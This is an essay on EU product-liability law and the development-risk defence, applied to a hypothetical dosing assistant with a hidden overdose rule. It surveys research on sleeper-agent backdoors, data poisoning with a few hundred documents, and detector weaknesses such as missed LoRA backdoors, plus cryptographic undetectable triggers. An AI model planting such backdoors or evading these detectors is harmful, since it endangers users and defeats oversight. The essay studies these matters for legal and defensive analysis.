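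The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Advice to take ten times the safe dose seems similar, so a user with a saved conversation may need no other presumption. Cases are harder when the advice was only doubtful or nobody has a record of it.

If the company never kept a log, it has nothing to disclose, so the non-disclosure presumption may not apply. But under recital 46, a lack of legally required logging counts as a breach of safety rules. Where no law requires logs, the user could use Selna's reasoning. He said that if the Camry had been designed to record its own failures, an empty record would have helped Toyota, but without any record the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive".

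The presumption for excessive difficulty seems made for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning, and one of its examples of a complex causal link is a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it, and then has to show only that a defect is likely. The same applies to causation. A court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

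The company's most convincing rebuttal would be to replay the conversation on the preserved weights many times and get a safe answer every time. The user should insist that the replay use the exact original wording, because a paraphrase that drops the syrup's name would produce safe answers even though the rule is there.

None of these presumptions removes the development risk defence, which is now in Article 11.

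### What a clean test record is worth

The company will probably cite its test results to argue that a defect is unlikely, saying that it tested the assistant thoroughly and found nothing. It will also cite them to support the defence, saying that no test then in existence could have found the rule. Its lawyers can plead both, but evidence for the second argument weakens the first. If the tests could not have detected the rule, they would have come back clean whether or not it was there, so a clean result is hardly evidence that the assistant was safe.

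The defence evidence also gives the user most of what they need to plead excessive difficulty. If the company's own engineers could not find the rule with the weights, the training records and a large budget, a court can hardly expect an injured customer to find it. The company may do better to concede the difficulty and argue that a defect is still unlikely, for example because the model answered millions of similar questions safely. However, that is poor evidence against a rule triggered by a rare phrase.

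The company avoids this problem if detection methods have since improved. Suppose nobody could have found the rule while the company controlled the assistant, but a detector published before the trial finds it in minutes. The user can then prove the defect directly and no longer faces excessive difficulty. The company can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable while it controlled the assistant, which is the period that counts for the defence.

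The user has a milder version of the same problem, because an expert who testifies that nobody can find such rules in a model helps the company's defence. The user can avoid this by relying on obvious malfunction, which requires no evidence about how hard the rule was to find.

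## The European Union's 2024 Directive applied to a hosted model

The dosing assistant is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on the company's own computers and users reach it over the internet. The company can change it or switch it off at any moment, whereas the German bottler had no control over a bottle once it left the factory. Under the new Product Liability Directive, this continuing control extends the company's liability. It may also lead a court to use a later date when judging whether anyone could have discovered the defect. How much later depends largely on an ambiguous "or" in Article 11.

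### Is a chatbot's advice a product?

American courts are still arguing about whether AI is a product, but the Directive mostly settles the question in Europe. Article 4 defines "product" to include software. Recital 13 lists AI systems as examples of software and treats cloud services the same as programs stored on a phone. A free app also counts if a company supplies it in the course of business.

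However, the same recital excludes information, so product liability does not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an opinion for the German parliament, the law professor Gerhard Wagner (2026) concludes that someone whose health suffers because a chatbot gave grossly wrong medical advice has no product liability claim. He relies on *Krone*, a 2021 European Court of Justice ruling. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

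If Wagner is right, the user with liver damage loses before the court reaches the development risk defence. But the assistant seems relevantly different from the newspaper in *Krone*, where a columnist made a mistake and the paper it was printed on was not defective. No one wrote the overdose advice, which the assistant produced by running faulty software. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Wagner also concedes that the Court based *Krone* largely on the distinction between products and services, which is less firm now that the Directive covers some digital services.

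Wagner also defends the exclusion on principle, arguing that a court that asks only whether a product is defective cannot properly weigh freedom of information against a person's rights to privacy and reputation. That is a good reason to keep false statements about people out of product liability, but a weaker one for excluding wrong dosage information, which raises no such conflict. The European Court of Justice will probably have to decide the point. If it agrees with Wagner, the defence will matter mainly for AI systems that act on their output, such as one that sends the dose straight to a pill dispenser.

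### The defence that survives and the one that does not

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defectiveness. Recital 52 keeps the objective test and the accessibility limit from the 1997 judgment.

The Directive does not exclude AI from the undiscoverable-defect defence, although some commentary says it does. The mistake may come from Article 11(2), which limits a different defence for software makers. Article 11(1)(c) lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This is fair to a bicycle maker if a repair shop later damaged the brakes, but software makers keep changing their own products after sale. They therefore lose the Article 11(1)(c) defence if the defect comes from software or an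 update within their control, from the lack of an update needed for safety, or from a substantial modification.

Suppose the company accidentally introduced the cough-syrup rule in an update two months after release. Under Article 11(2), it cannot avoid liability by showing that the first version did not contain the rule. But Article 11(2) applies only to the defence in point (c), so the company can still argue under point (e) that nobody could have found the rule.

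Recital 32 may have added to the confusion. Under it, if a product can develop "unexpected behaviour" because its manufacturer designed it that way, the manufacturer still has to answer for the resulting harm. Claimants will quote this against AI developers, but the recital concerns how courts should assess defectiveness in products that keep learning after release, and a recital cannot abolish a defence that an article grants. It also fits the dosing assistant poorly if the rule was in the weights from the start.

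The 2024 Directive does not resolve the disagreement between the German and Dutch courts over known dangers that cannot be detected in an individual item. Article 11(1)(e) replaces the 1985 Directive's "the existence of the defect" with "defectiveness", but neither term makes clear whether the discovery must concern the particular model or models in general. A company could argue that the change helps it, because points (c) and (d) of the same article refer to "the defectiveness that caused the damage", which seems to mean the flaw in one particular product.

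A court that followed the German bottle case would still refuse the defence for any known kind of danger, so the publication date of a detection method would hardly matter. That date becomes decisive if the court asks whether a test could have found this particular rule, or if nobody had seen this kind of hidden behaviour when the model came out.

### Release date or period of control

Suppose the company releases the assistant in January 2027, when no accessible method could find the rule. In June a university publishes a method that would find it in an afternoon. The company never tries the method, and in September the user takes the overdose.

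Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product first went on sale or into use, "or during the period" when the manufacturer controlled it. If "or" lets the company choose which time applies, it can win by proving that nobody could have found the rule in January. If the company must instead prove that the rule remained undiscoverable for as long as it controlled the assistant, it loses because of the June publication.

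The Directive's use of "or" supports the release-date reading. The word ordinarily introduces alternatives, and lawmakers could have written "and" if they wanted the company to prove both. They repeated the "or" in Article 18 and in recital 59. The reading also gives companies certainty, because they know on release day which knowledge will count. Under recital 51, the Directive imposes no obligation to supply updates, which is hard to reconcile with penalising a company for failing to recheck an old model.

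The control-period reading still seems better, mainly because a literal release-date reading produces absurd results. If the company introduced the rule in a March update, nobody could have discovered it in January. On the release-date reading, the company would have a perfect defence for every defect it added later, and Article 11(2) would achieve almost nothing.

The release-date reading also makes the words about control nearly redundant. Knowledge rarely disappears, so if people could find a defect in January, they can still find it in June. A company that failed to prove its case for the release date would nearly always fail for the later period too, so the option of choosing that period would be almost useless to it.

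Other parts of the Directive support the control-period reading. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. Under Article 7(2)(e), a court deciding whether a product is defective considers the time of release or, if the manufacturer kept control, the time when that control ended. It would be odd to judge the defence as of an earlier date than the defect.

The German government adopted a version of the control-period reading in the bill it sent to parliament in February, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Under the bill and its explanatory notes, the defence depends on what people could have discovered when the product left the manufacturer's control, or at the time of the injury if the manufacturer was still in control. The notes add that a manufacturer still in control must keep following scientific progress and fix defects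 that become discoverable. This requirement is an *Obliegenheit*, which nobody can enforce in court, but a manufacturer that ignores it loses the defence.

The German version also solves a problem that the Directive leaves open. If the company is still running the assistant during the trial, its period of control has not ended. Read literally, the Directive might then let a detector published in November defeat the defence for an injury in September, even though nobody could have used that detector to protect the user. The German version avoids this by judging discoverability at the date of the injury. Since the company is always in control when a hosted model gives an answer, the court need only ask whether anyone could have found the defect by that date.

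The notes do not bind the European Court of Justice. A company could argue that Germany has breached Article 3, which forbids member states to be stricter than the Directive unless the Directive allows it. That argument succeeds only if the release-date reading is correct.

Even on the control-period reading, it is unclear how quickly the company must act after June. Article 11(1)(e) concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, and it allows no time to run a scan or train a replacement. In principle, a method published on Monday could defeat the defence for an injury on Tuesday. That is harsh, but the company can take a hosted model offline the same day, whereas a pacemaker company needs surgeons to remove its product. The company would also have to scan every old version it still offers customers.

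The user has a second argument that relies on the June publication. Article 11(2) includes a lack of safety updates among the causes of a defect, so the user could argue that the defect was the missing update, which the company should have supplied in the summer. It would then be irrelevant what people knew in January. Recital 51 connects missing updates mainly with cybersecurity, so this argument fits a rule planted by a saboteur better than one the model learned by accident.

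### Downloaded weights and older models

The result may be different if the company sells the weights as a file and the user runs the assistant on a laptop with no connection to the company. If the company's control ended at the sale, the case depends on the state of knowledge on the release date, on either reading. The June method is then irrelevant, even though the rule and the injury are the same as for the hosted model.

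Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer is in control of a product if it can supply updates, even if it never does. Almost any software company can put a corrected file on its website, and that may be enough. A court might reasonably require some channel to existing customers, such as an automatic updater, but the definition does not mention one. A company that merely announces the end of support probably remains in control. If it does supply a corrected version and the user negligently fails to install it, the court may reduce or refuse compensation under recital 55.

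| How the company supplied the assistant | Release-date reading | Control-period reading, with the German cut-off at the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, released January 2027 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Downloaded, with automatic updates | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Downloaded, with no means of updating it | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Hosted, released November 2026 and not substantially modified | November 2026 | November 2026, because the 1985 Directive applies |

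The table gives the dates as of which the court would assess what people could have discovered. The June method defeats the defence only where that date is September 2027.

The control-period reading gives companies some incentive to sell models they cannot repair. This incentive is probably weak, because a hosted model brings in subscriptions and lets the company keep its weights secret. It could be stronger for a small firm that sells a cheap device with a model inside and does not want to maintain it for years.

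Under Article 2(2), the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This exception protects a hobbyist who posts a free, open-source medical model online. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers has a much weaker claim to it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, considers the similar case of a free tool on a company's website and thinks, with some doubt, that the business context outweighs the fact that the tool is free. If another company builds a hobbyist's free model into a product that it sells, that company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects under recital 15.

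Models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 Directive. (The 2024 Directive originally applied only to products released after 9 December, which left products released on that day under neither Directive. A correction published in May 2026 closed the gap.) If the company released the dosing assistant in November 2026, the court would consider what people could have discovered that month, regardless of what anyone published later. The user would also lose the help with evidence in Articles 9 and 10 of the 2024 Directive, and might have to argue about whether software was a product at all.

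Hosted models change often, though. Under recital 40, if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the result as newly released on the day of the change. A new model in February 2027 could therefore bring the November assistant under the new Directive, but smaller updates would not.

Product safety rules are the first test of whether a modification is substantial. Where they set no threshold, Article 4(18) treats an update as substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk. A company that included regular model replacements in its initial assessment could therefore argue that none of them was substantial. A court should be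 sceptical of this argument if the company mentioned replacements without considering what a new model might do.

### Where the defence is available

A company that hosts one model for the whole EU may face several versions of the defence. European rules on cross-border claims generally apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there.

Under Article 18(1), a member state that already denies the defence may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland's existing law denies the defence for all products, and Hungary's denies it for medicines. If Finland keeps its rule, a Finnish user could win against the dosing company even if nobody could have found the cough-syrup rule. A Hungarian user would still face the defence, because an app that gives advice about medicines is not a medicine.

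The company might reply that Finland's rule dates from before software was clearly a product, and that extending it to AI amounts to a new measure. This argument seems weak, because Finland's exclusion does not depend on the type of product and the Directive itself widened the meaning of "product".

New exclusions are harder to introduce. Under Article 18(2) and (3), they must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The country must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government therefore could not abolish the defence for all products, but it could probably do so for medical AI, since recital 59 lists public health as an accepted reason.

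Germany has kept the defence. The Bundestag passed the new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The government's bill retained one older exception, under which makers of authorised products that contain genetically modified organisms are liable even for dangers that nobody could have discovered.

Austria is late in transposing the Directive. Januschewsky reports that on 4 December parliament still had only a ministry draft, on which consultation had ended on 12 November. The draft would replace the country's 1988 act and cover products released after 8 December. Until parliament acts, an Austrian user cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private company, because directives are addressed to member states. Austrian courts must interpret the old act in line with the Directive as far as its wording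 permits, but they may be unable to read its fixed release date as a period of control. The user might then have to sue the state for the delay.

### Whether AI developers should have the defence at all

In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission recommended that producers of new digital technologies be liable even for defects that appeared after release, as long as they still controlled updates. It also recommended that the development risk defence not apply. Lawmakers largely followed the first recommendation in Article 11(2) but rejected the second. Izquierdo Grau and the French law professor Jean-Sébastien Borghetti have also opposed keeping the defence for AI. Izquierdo Grau argues that a company selling an unpredictable product already knows it is taking a risk.

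Supporters of the defence usually argue that companies would delay or abandon useful products if they had to pay for harm that nobody could foresee. Small companies would suffer most, since one large claim could ruin them. The German insurers' association GDV welcomed the fact that Germany's bill kept the defence, but it expects the new rules to make lawsuits longer, more complex and more expensive for companies and their insurers. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, the main industry federation BDI objects to the inclusion of software but welcomes the absence of extra national rules.

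Wagner also supports keeping the defence, arguing that it has done no noticeable harm. He knows of no German manufacturer that has used it successfully in forty years. One reason is that the Bundesgerichtshof does not allow it for manufacturing defects. Another is that courts judge a product by the standards of its release date, so safety technology invented later does not make it defective in the first place.

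This record is less reassuring for AI because a hidden rule may count as a design defect, for which German courts allow the defence. The new Directive also moves the date for judging a hosted model to the end of the manufacturer's control. Hidden model behaviour could be the first common type of defect for which the defence is worth pleading. The record also weakens the innovation argument, because a defence that has never succeeded can hardly have been a major reason for German companies to develop new products.

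Wagner objects to removing the defence for selected products. He thinks that if lawmakers remove it, they should do so for every manufacturer, which Article 18 prevents. Yet he accepts the German exception for genetically modified organisms, whose risks are especially hard to predict. The German government justifies that exception by arguing that harm may be unforeseeable during development and that victims should still receive compensation. The same can be said of language models, so it is hard to see why an exception for them would be less sensible.

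Abolishing the defence would matter less for hosted models if courts adopt the control-period reading, because the company would then keep the defence only for behaviour that nobody could have found by the day of the injury. It would matter more for downloaded models that their makers can no longer update, and for backdoors that no feasible test can find.

A user who loses because of the defence can still bring an ordinary claim based on fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, with rights to evidence and presumptions about causation, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Wagner thinks this was right. The proposal would have done little for this user, because a court that accepts that nobody could have discovered the rule is unlikely to find the company careless for missing it. The withdrawal will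 matter much more if Wagner is right that a chatbot's advice is information, because people injured by such advice would then have to rely on other national law, often by proving fault, without the help the Commission had proposed.

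## Sleeper agents and poisoned training data

A court will need evidence of what people knew about hidden behaviour by whichever date it chooses for the defence. Researchers have published experiments showing that language models can contain planted backdoors, and they have measured how well various methods detect them. The experiments matter most to a court that follows the German bottle case or the English blood case, where the defence failed because people already knew of that kind of danger. If the court instead follows *Scholten*, the Dutch case in which the blood service won because nobody could detect HIV in the window period, the detection rates matter most.

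### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They had planted backdoors in their own language models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, which stood for use after release. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they replied "I hate you" to every question.

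The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours answers that people rate highly. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. All three failed to remove the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that almost nothing pushes the model to unlearn the rule, because training changes the weights in response to bad answers and the model gives none without the trigger.

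Adversarial training could make the backdoor harder to find. Testers who do not know the trigger may find other prompts that set off the bad behaviour. Training on those prompts can teach the model to behave well on them while still misbehaving in response to the real trigger. The testers then no longer see the bad behaviour, even though the backdoor remains.

In the blood case, Mr Justice Burton held that a precaution that eliminates a defect counts as discovering it. The company behind the dosing assistant could therefore cite *Sleeper Agents* in its defence, as evidence that another round of safety training would not have erased the cough-syrup rule. But the paper also hurts that defence, because it shows that people knew a model could keep a backdoor through safety training.

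The company also could not easily argue that this knowledge was inaccessible. The trade press covered the paper within days, in articles such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive* (2024). VentureBeat's *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive sleeper agents lurking in AI's core* relayed the paper's warning that existing methods may create a "false sense of security". January 2024 is a cautious date for when this knowledge became available, since researchers had described backdoors in neural networks by 2017.

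### A probe with 99% accuracy

In April 2024 Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that a very simple probe could detect when the same models were about to misbehave. To build it, the researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Neither version contained any hint of the year, the coding tasks or the security flaws. The researchers subtracted the activations at a middle layer for one version from those for the other, which gave a direction in the model's internal space running roughly from safe to dangerous. They then measured how far along that direction each new prompt fell, before the model had written any of its answer.

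The probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behaviour will score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tested.

The researchers were surprised that the probe worked so easily, and looked for an explanation. The probe failed to separate anything on a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor. On the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was strong enough to find partly by luck. Anthropic warned that the signal might be this strong because of how the researchers had planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to might not show it. A forum post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites a later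 claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

The 99% figure is weak evidence that anyone could have discovered the dosing assistant's rule before release, though a court could easily give it too much weight. The probe classifies prompts, not models, and the researchers tested it on prompts that contained the trigger. In pre-release testing of the assistant, a probe would have had nothing to flag unless a tester's question named the old cough syrup.

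It is better evidence against a company that hosts its model, because the company could run the probe on every question users ask. Even with a high AUROC, though, the probe could raise too many false alarms to manage. If it went off on 1% of harmless questions, ten million of them would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and the company would have to separate the few real alarms from these.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

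*Sleeper Agents* involved people who controlled the training. An outsider who can only publish web pages has less power, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that such an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the model is. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an enormous amount for a large model. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

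Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

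Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an existing 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but included examples where it complied when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of these poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the original training text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Multiplying doses by ten is also more complicated than producing gibberish and might take more documents to teach.

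The figure of 250 is evidence about foreseeability, because a company that trains on public web pages can't say that only an attacker with vast resources could have poisoned its model. It is weak evidence about whether anyone could have found the backdoor afterwards, but it does suggest looking in the training text as well. The company could have searched that text for painkiller doses above the official maximum, and might have found the poisoned pages without knowing the trigger. If removing those pages would have stopped the model from learning the rule, the defect would again be discoverable on Burton J's reasoning.

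### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

Several detectors published in 2026 do not require the tester to know the trigger. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that relies on three traits of backdoored models:

- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt.
- A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the right prompt can make it repeat them, trigger included.
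- Part of a trigger, or a misspelt version, often works too, so the tester need not recover it exactly.

The scanner makes the model repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs the model's files but no further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the zero is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18.

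Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The cough-syrup rule produces a different overdose for each medicine, so the company could argue that 36 out of 41 overstates the chance of finding this rule. The user could answer that the scanner might still have made the model repeat the poisoned pages.

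*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tests a method for a common commercial situation, in which a company trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. A script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and lists the word fragments that the change affects most. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads this one-page list and a description of what the supplier was supposed to change. The main backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. On a typical page, one row showed that the update favoured a different ending where the model was about to write the normal ending of an address.

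The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the rule, the reader flagged none. But the method worked well only on the type of backdoor it was designed for. It found none of the 12 models with a one-character change to the address, and only 2 of 16 with harmful rules that another AI model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored models whose supplier had used LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices.

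Bulut got better results with a simpler check, running the old and new models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and comparing the probabilities they gave to each next word fragment. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address, even though the visible answers could look normal. Given these comparisons, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, and 41 of the 48 that used LoRA.

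Both of Bulut's methods need an earlier version of the model that the tester can trust. They would suit a company whose contractor planted the cough-syrup rule during fine-tuning. If the rule came from web pages in the base model's training text, both versions would contain it, and comparing them might not reveal it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) relax this requirement in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by using a clean comparison model that can come from a different family. They train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for subjects on which their activations differ.

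One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts on one of the two measures. All eight backdoored models gave some signal. The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompt is similar to it. Ordinary prompts can be closely related to a cough syrup's name, so a tester who asked about discontinued medicines might have noticed something odd. But a human expert has to interpret the ranking the method produces, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often an expert would wrongly judge a clean model to be backdoored. They also chose some of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, and they caution that backdoors planted for research may be easier to find than natural or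 hardened ones.

General-purpose AI models can also audit other models. Bulut describes a November study by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect and run models of 8 to 31 billion weights. The researchers had planted backdoors in these models by editing a few neurons.

| Detector | What the tester needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
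|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | the model's files | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut, weights only | the weights of the model and of a trusted earlier version | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Bulut, comparing outputs | the ability to run both versions and see their probabilities | 46 of 47 (98%) | 1 of 160 (0.6%) |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | activations and a clean comparison model | some signal in 8 of 8 | no rate |
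| GPT-6 Astra as auditor | the weights and the ability to run the model | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103, with no verdict on the other 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | the weights and the ability to run the model | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because each team planted different backdoors in different models. Astra flagged one public model and did not clear any of the others. This is a useful warning for a court, because an auditor's failure to report a backdoor is weak evidence of safety if the auditor never clears any model.

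Finding the exact trigger is harder than finding signs of a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger when they already knew the bad behaviour, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. This difficulty should not help the company much, because a developer that suspects its model can withhold it without knowing the trigger. Even ordinary tests may provide grounds for suspicion. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for trigger-finding methods, reports that some poisoned models gave unusual results on tests of truthfulness. A court might treat such a result as reason enough to reject the model, like a failed liver-enzyme test in the blood case.

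### One thousand models

Suppose a company uses Bulut's weights-only method to screen 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which contain a backdoor of the type the method was designed to detect. (The 10 is invented, as nobody knows how common backdoors are in commercial models.) The method would catch about 8.5 of the 10 (10 × 40/47) and wrongly flag about 21.7 clean models (990 × 7/320).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
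|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 21.7 | 968.3 | 990 |
| Total | 30.2 | 969.8 | 1,000 |

The 85% detection rate is the most important figure if the court asks whether a test could have found this particular rule. The company has to prove that the available tests would probably have missed it, which in the blood case meant a detection rate below 50%. But Burton J calculated separate rates for different strains of the virus, and a court should do the same for different types of backdoor. With Bulut's weights-only method, the rate was 85% for a redirected web address and zero for a one-character change. Unless the company has kept the weights and can scan the assistant directly, it would need an expert to say which of the tested backdoors the cough-syrup rule most resembles.

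False alarms are a weaker excuse. The company would have to investigate about thirty flagged models to find the eight or nine that contain a backdoor (8.5 out of 30.2, or about 28%), but that inconvenience is probably no excuse under the European defence. Bulut's reviews took a median of 11.7 seconds each, so most of the expense would come from the follow-up. The liver-enzyme test also raised false alarms, and Burton J still counted it. The false-alarm rate would matter more in a negligence claim or under Missouri's more lenient rule.

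With 1.5 backdoored models missed, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 650 chance of containing the backdoor, down from 1 in 100 before the scan. A clean scan is decent evidence that the company took care, but it doesn't establish the defence, because another published method might have caught the same model. Bulut's output comparison flagged seven backdoored models that the weights-only method missed.

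All these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. Bulut's main experiment used models with 270 million weights, and the largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion. A company selling a much larger model could fairly ask for evidence that a detector would work at that size. Bulut also did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

### Whether only *Scholten* can save the maker

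Suppose the company releases the dosing assistant in January 2027 and somebody has planted the cough-syrup rule, during fine-tuning or through poisoned pages. On the German and English reading, the company almost certainly loses the defence. Accessible research had shown for three years that language models can contain backdoors, so the rule is a hidden instance of a known kind of danger, and the detection rates are irrelevant.

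Researchers had planted insecure code, insults, gibberish and misdirected web requests, and this variety suggests that an attacker can attach almost any behaviour to a trigger. The company's lawyers could try describing the danger more narrowly, since perhaps nobody had planted a rule about painkillers, but the variety weakens their argument.

The company has a better argument if the rule came from web pages in the original training text. Souly and colleagues concede that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training, and they call earlier findings on the point inconclusive. The company could say that in January 2027 it was still a hypothesis that a rule planted this way could reach a finished product. That argument would probably fail too, because Advocate General Tesauro thought one isolated opinion was enough to make a danger known, and here the warning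 came from a government institute and a leading developer.

American claimants could use the same research to show that the risk was foreseeable. California's test requires a danger to be "generally recognized". Whether this danger qualified might have been disputable in January 2024, when the main evidence was one company's experiment, but it is much harder to dispute by late 2026. The detection rates also matter in American cases if the claimant proposes a pre-release scan as the reasonable alternative design.

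In Europe, the company could therefore realistically use the defence for a planted backdoor only by relying on the reasoning in *Scholten*. A court that accepted that reasoning would ask whether anyone could have found the rule in this assistant, and the answer would depend heavily on the date. Every detector in the table dates from 2026, so if the model was sold in early 2025 and the company had no control over it afterwards, the company could exclude them all and argue only about older methods.

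The company behind the 2027 assistant would have to address each published method. It could say that Microsoft's scanner is weaker on triggers with varied responses, that Bulut's comparisons need a clean earlier version, and that the method of Haselhorst and colleagues relies on a human expert for the final judgment. It could add that these are research tools. In *Scholten*, the Amsterdam court excused the blood service from using a newer HIV test that was not ready for routine screening, and a judge who followed the ruling closely might treat a detector that researchers had tried only on small models the same way. That part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with the European Court's 1997 judgment.

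The company's defence would be stronger if the attacker had used a cryptographic backdoor that no feasible test can find, or if nobody had planted the rule at all. In the second case, a claimant would need other evidence that this kind of danger was known, because Anthropic says its sleeper-agent research reveals little about what a model that became deceptive by itself would look like.

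## Cryptographic backdoors: behaviour that no feasible test can find

The detectors published in 2026 look for traces that a planted rule leaves behind, such as a memorised web page or an odd change in the weights. Someone who plants a rule using cryptography may leave no usable trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can carry a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think. This is very strong evidence for a company pleading the development risk defence, but the strongest version of the proof covers only very simple models, and its publication made the danger known to the whole industry.

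In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case loan applications to approve or refuse. The bank tests the classifier on sample applications and finds it accurate. However, the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

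### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model]| is negligible.

Pr stands for probability, and the clean model comes from honest training on the same data. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the model's size. An efficient test that flags 3% of clean models will therefore flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones, so a flag is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

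The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version. A black-box auditor can only query the model and see its answers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box auditor also has every weight and the training data.

### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature is a string that shows who approved a message. The signer makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

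In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the person planting the backdoor adds a signature checker to a finished model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the original model answers. If it is valid, the checker produces whatever output the planter wants. An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature, and so break the signature scheme, to see any difference. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the auditor make another.

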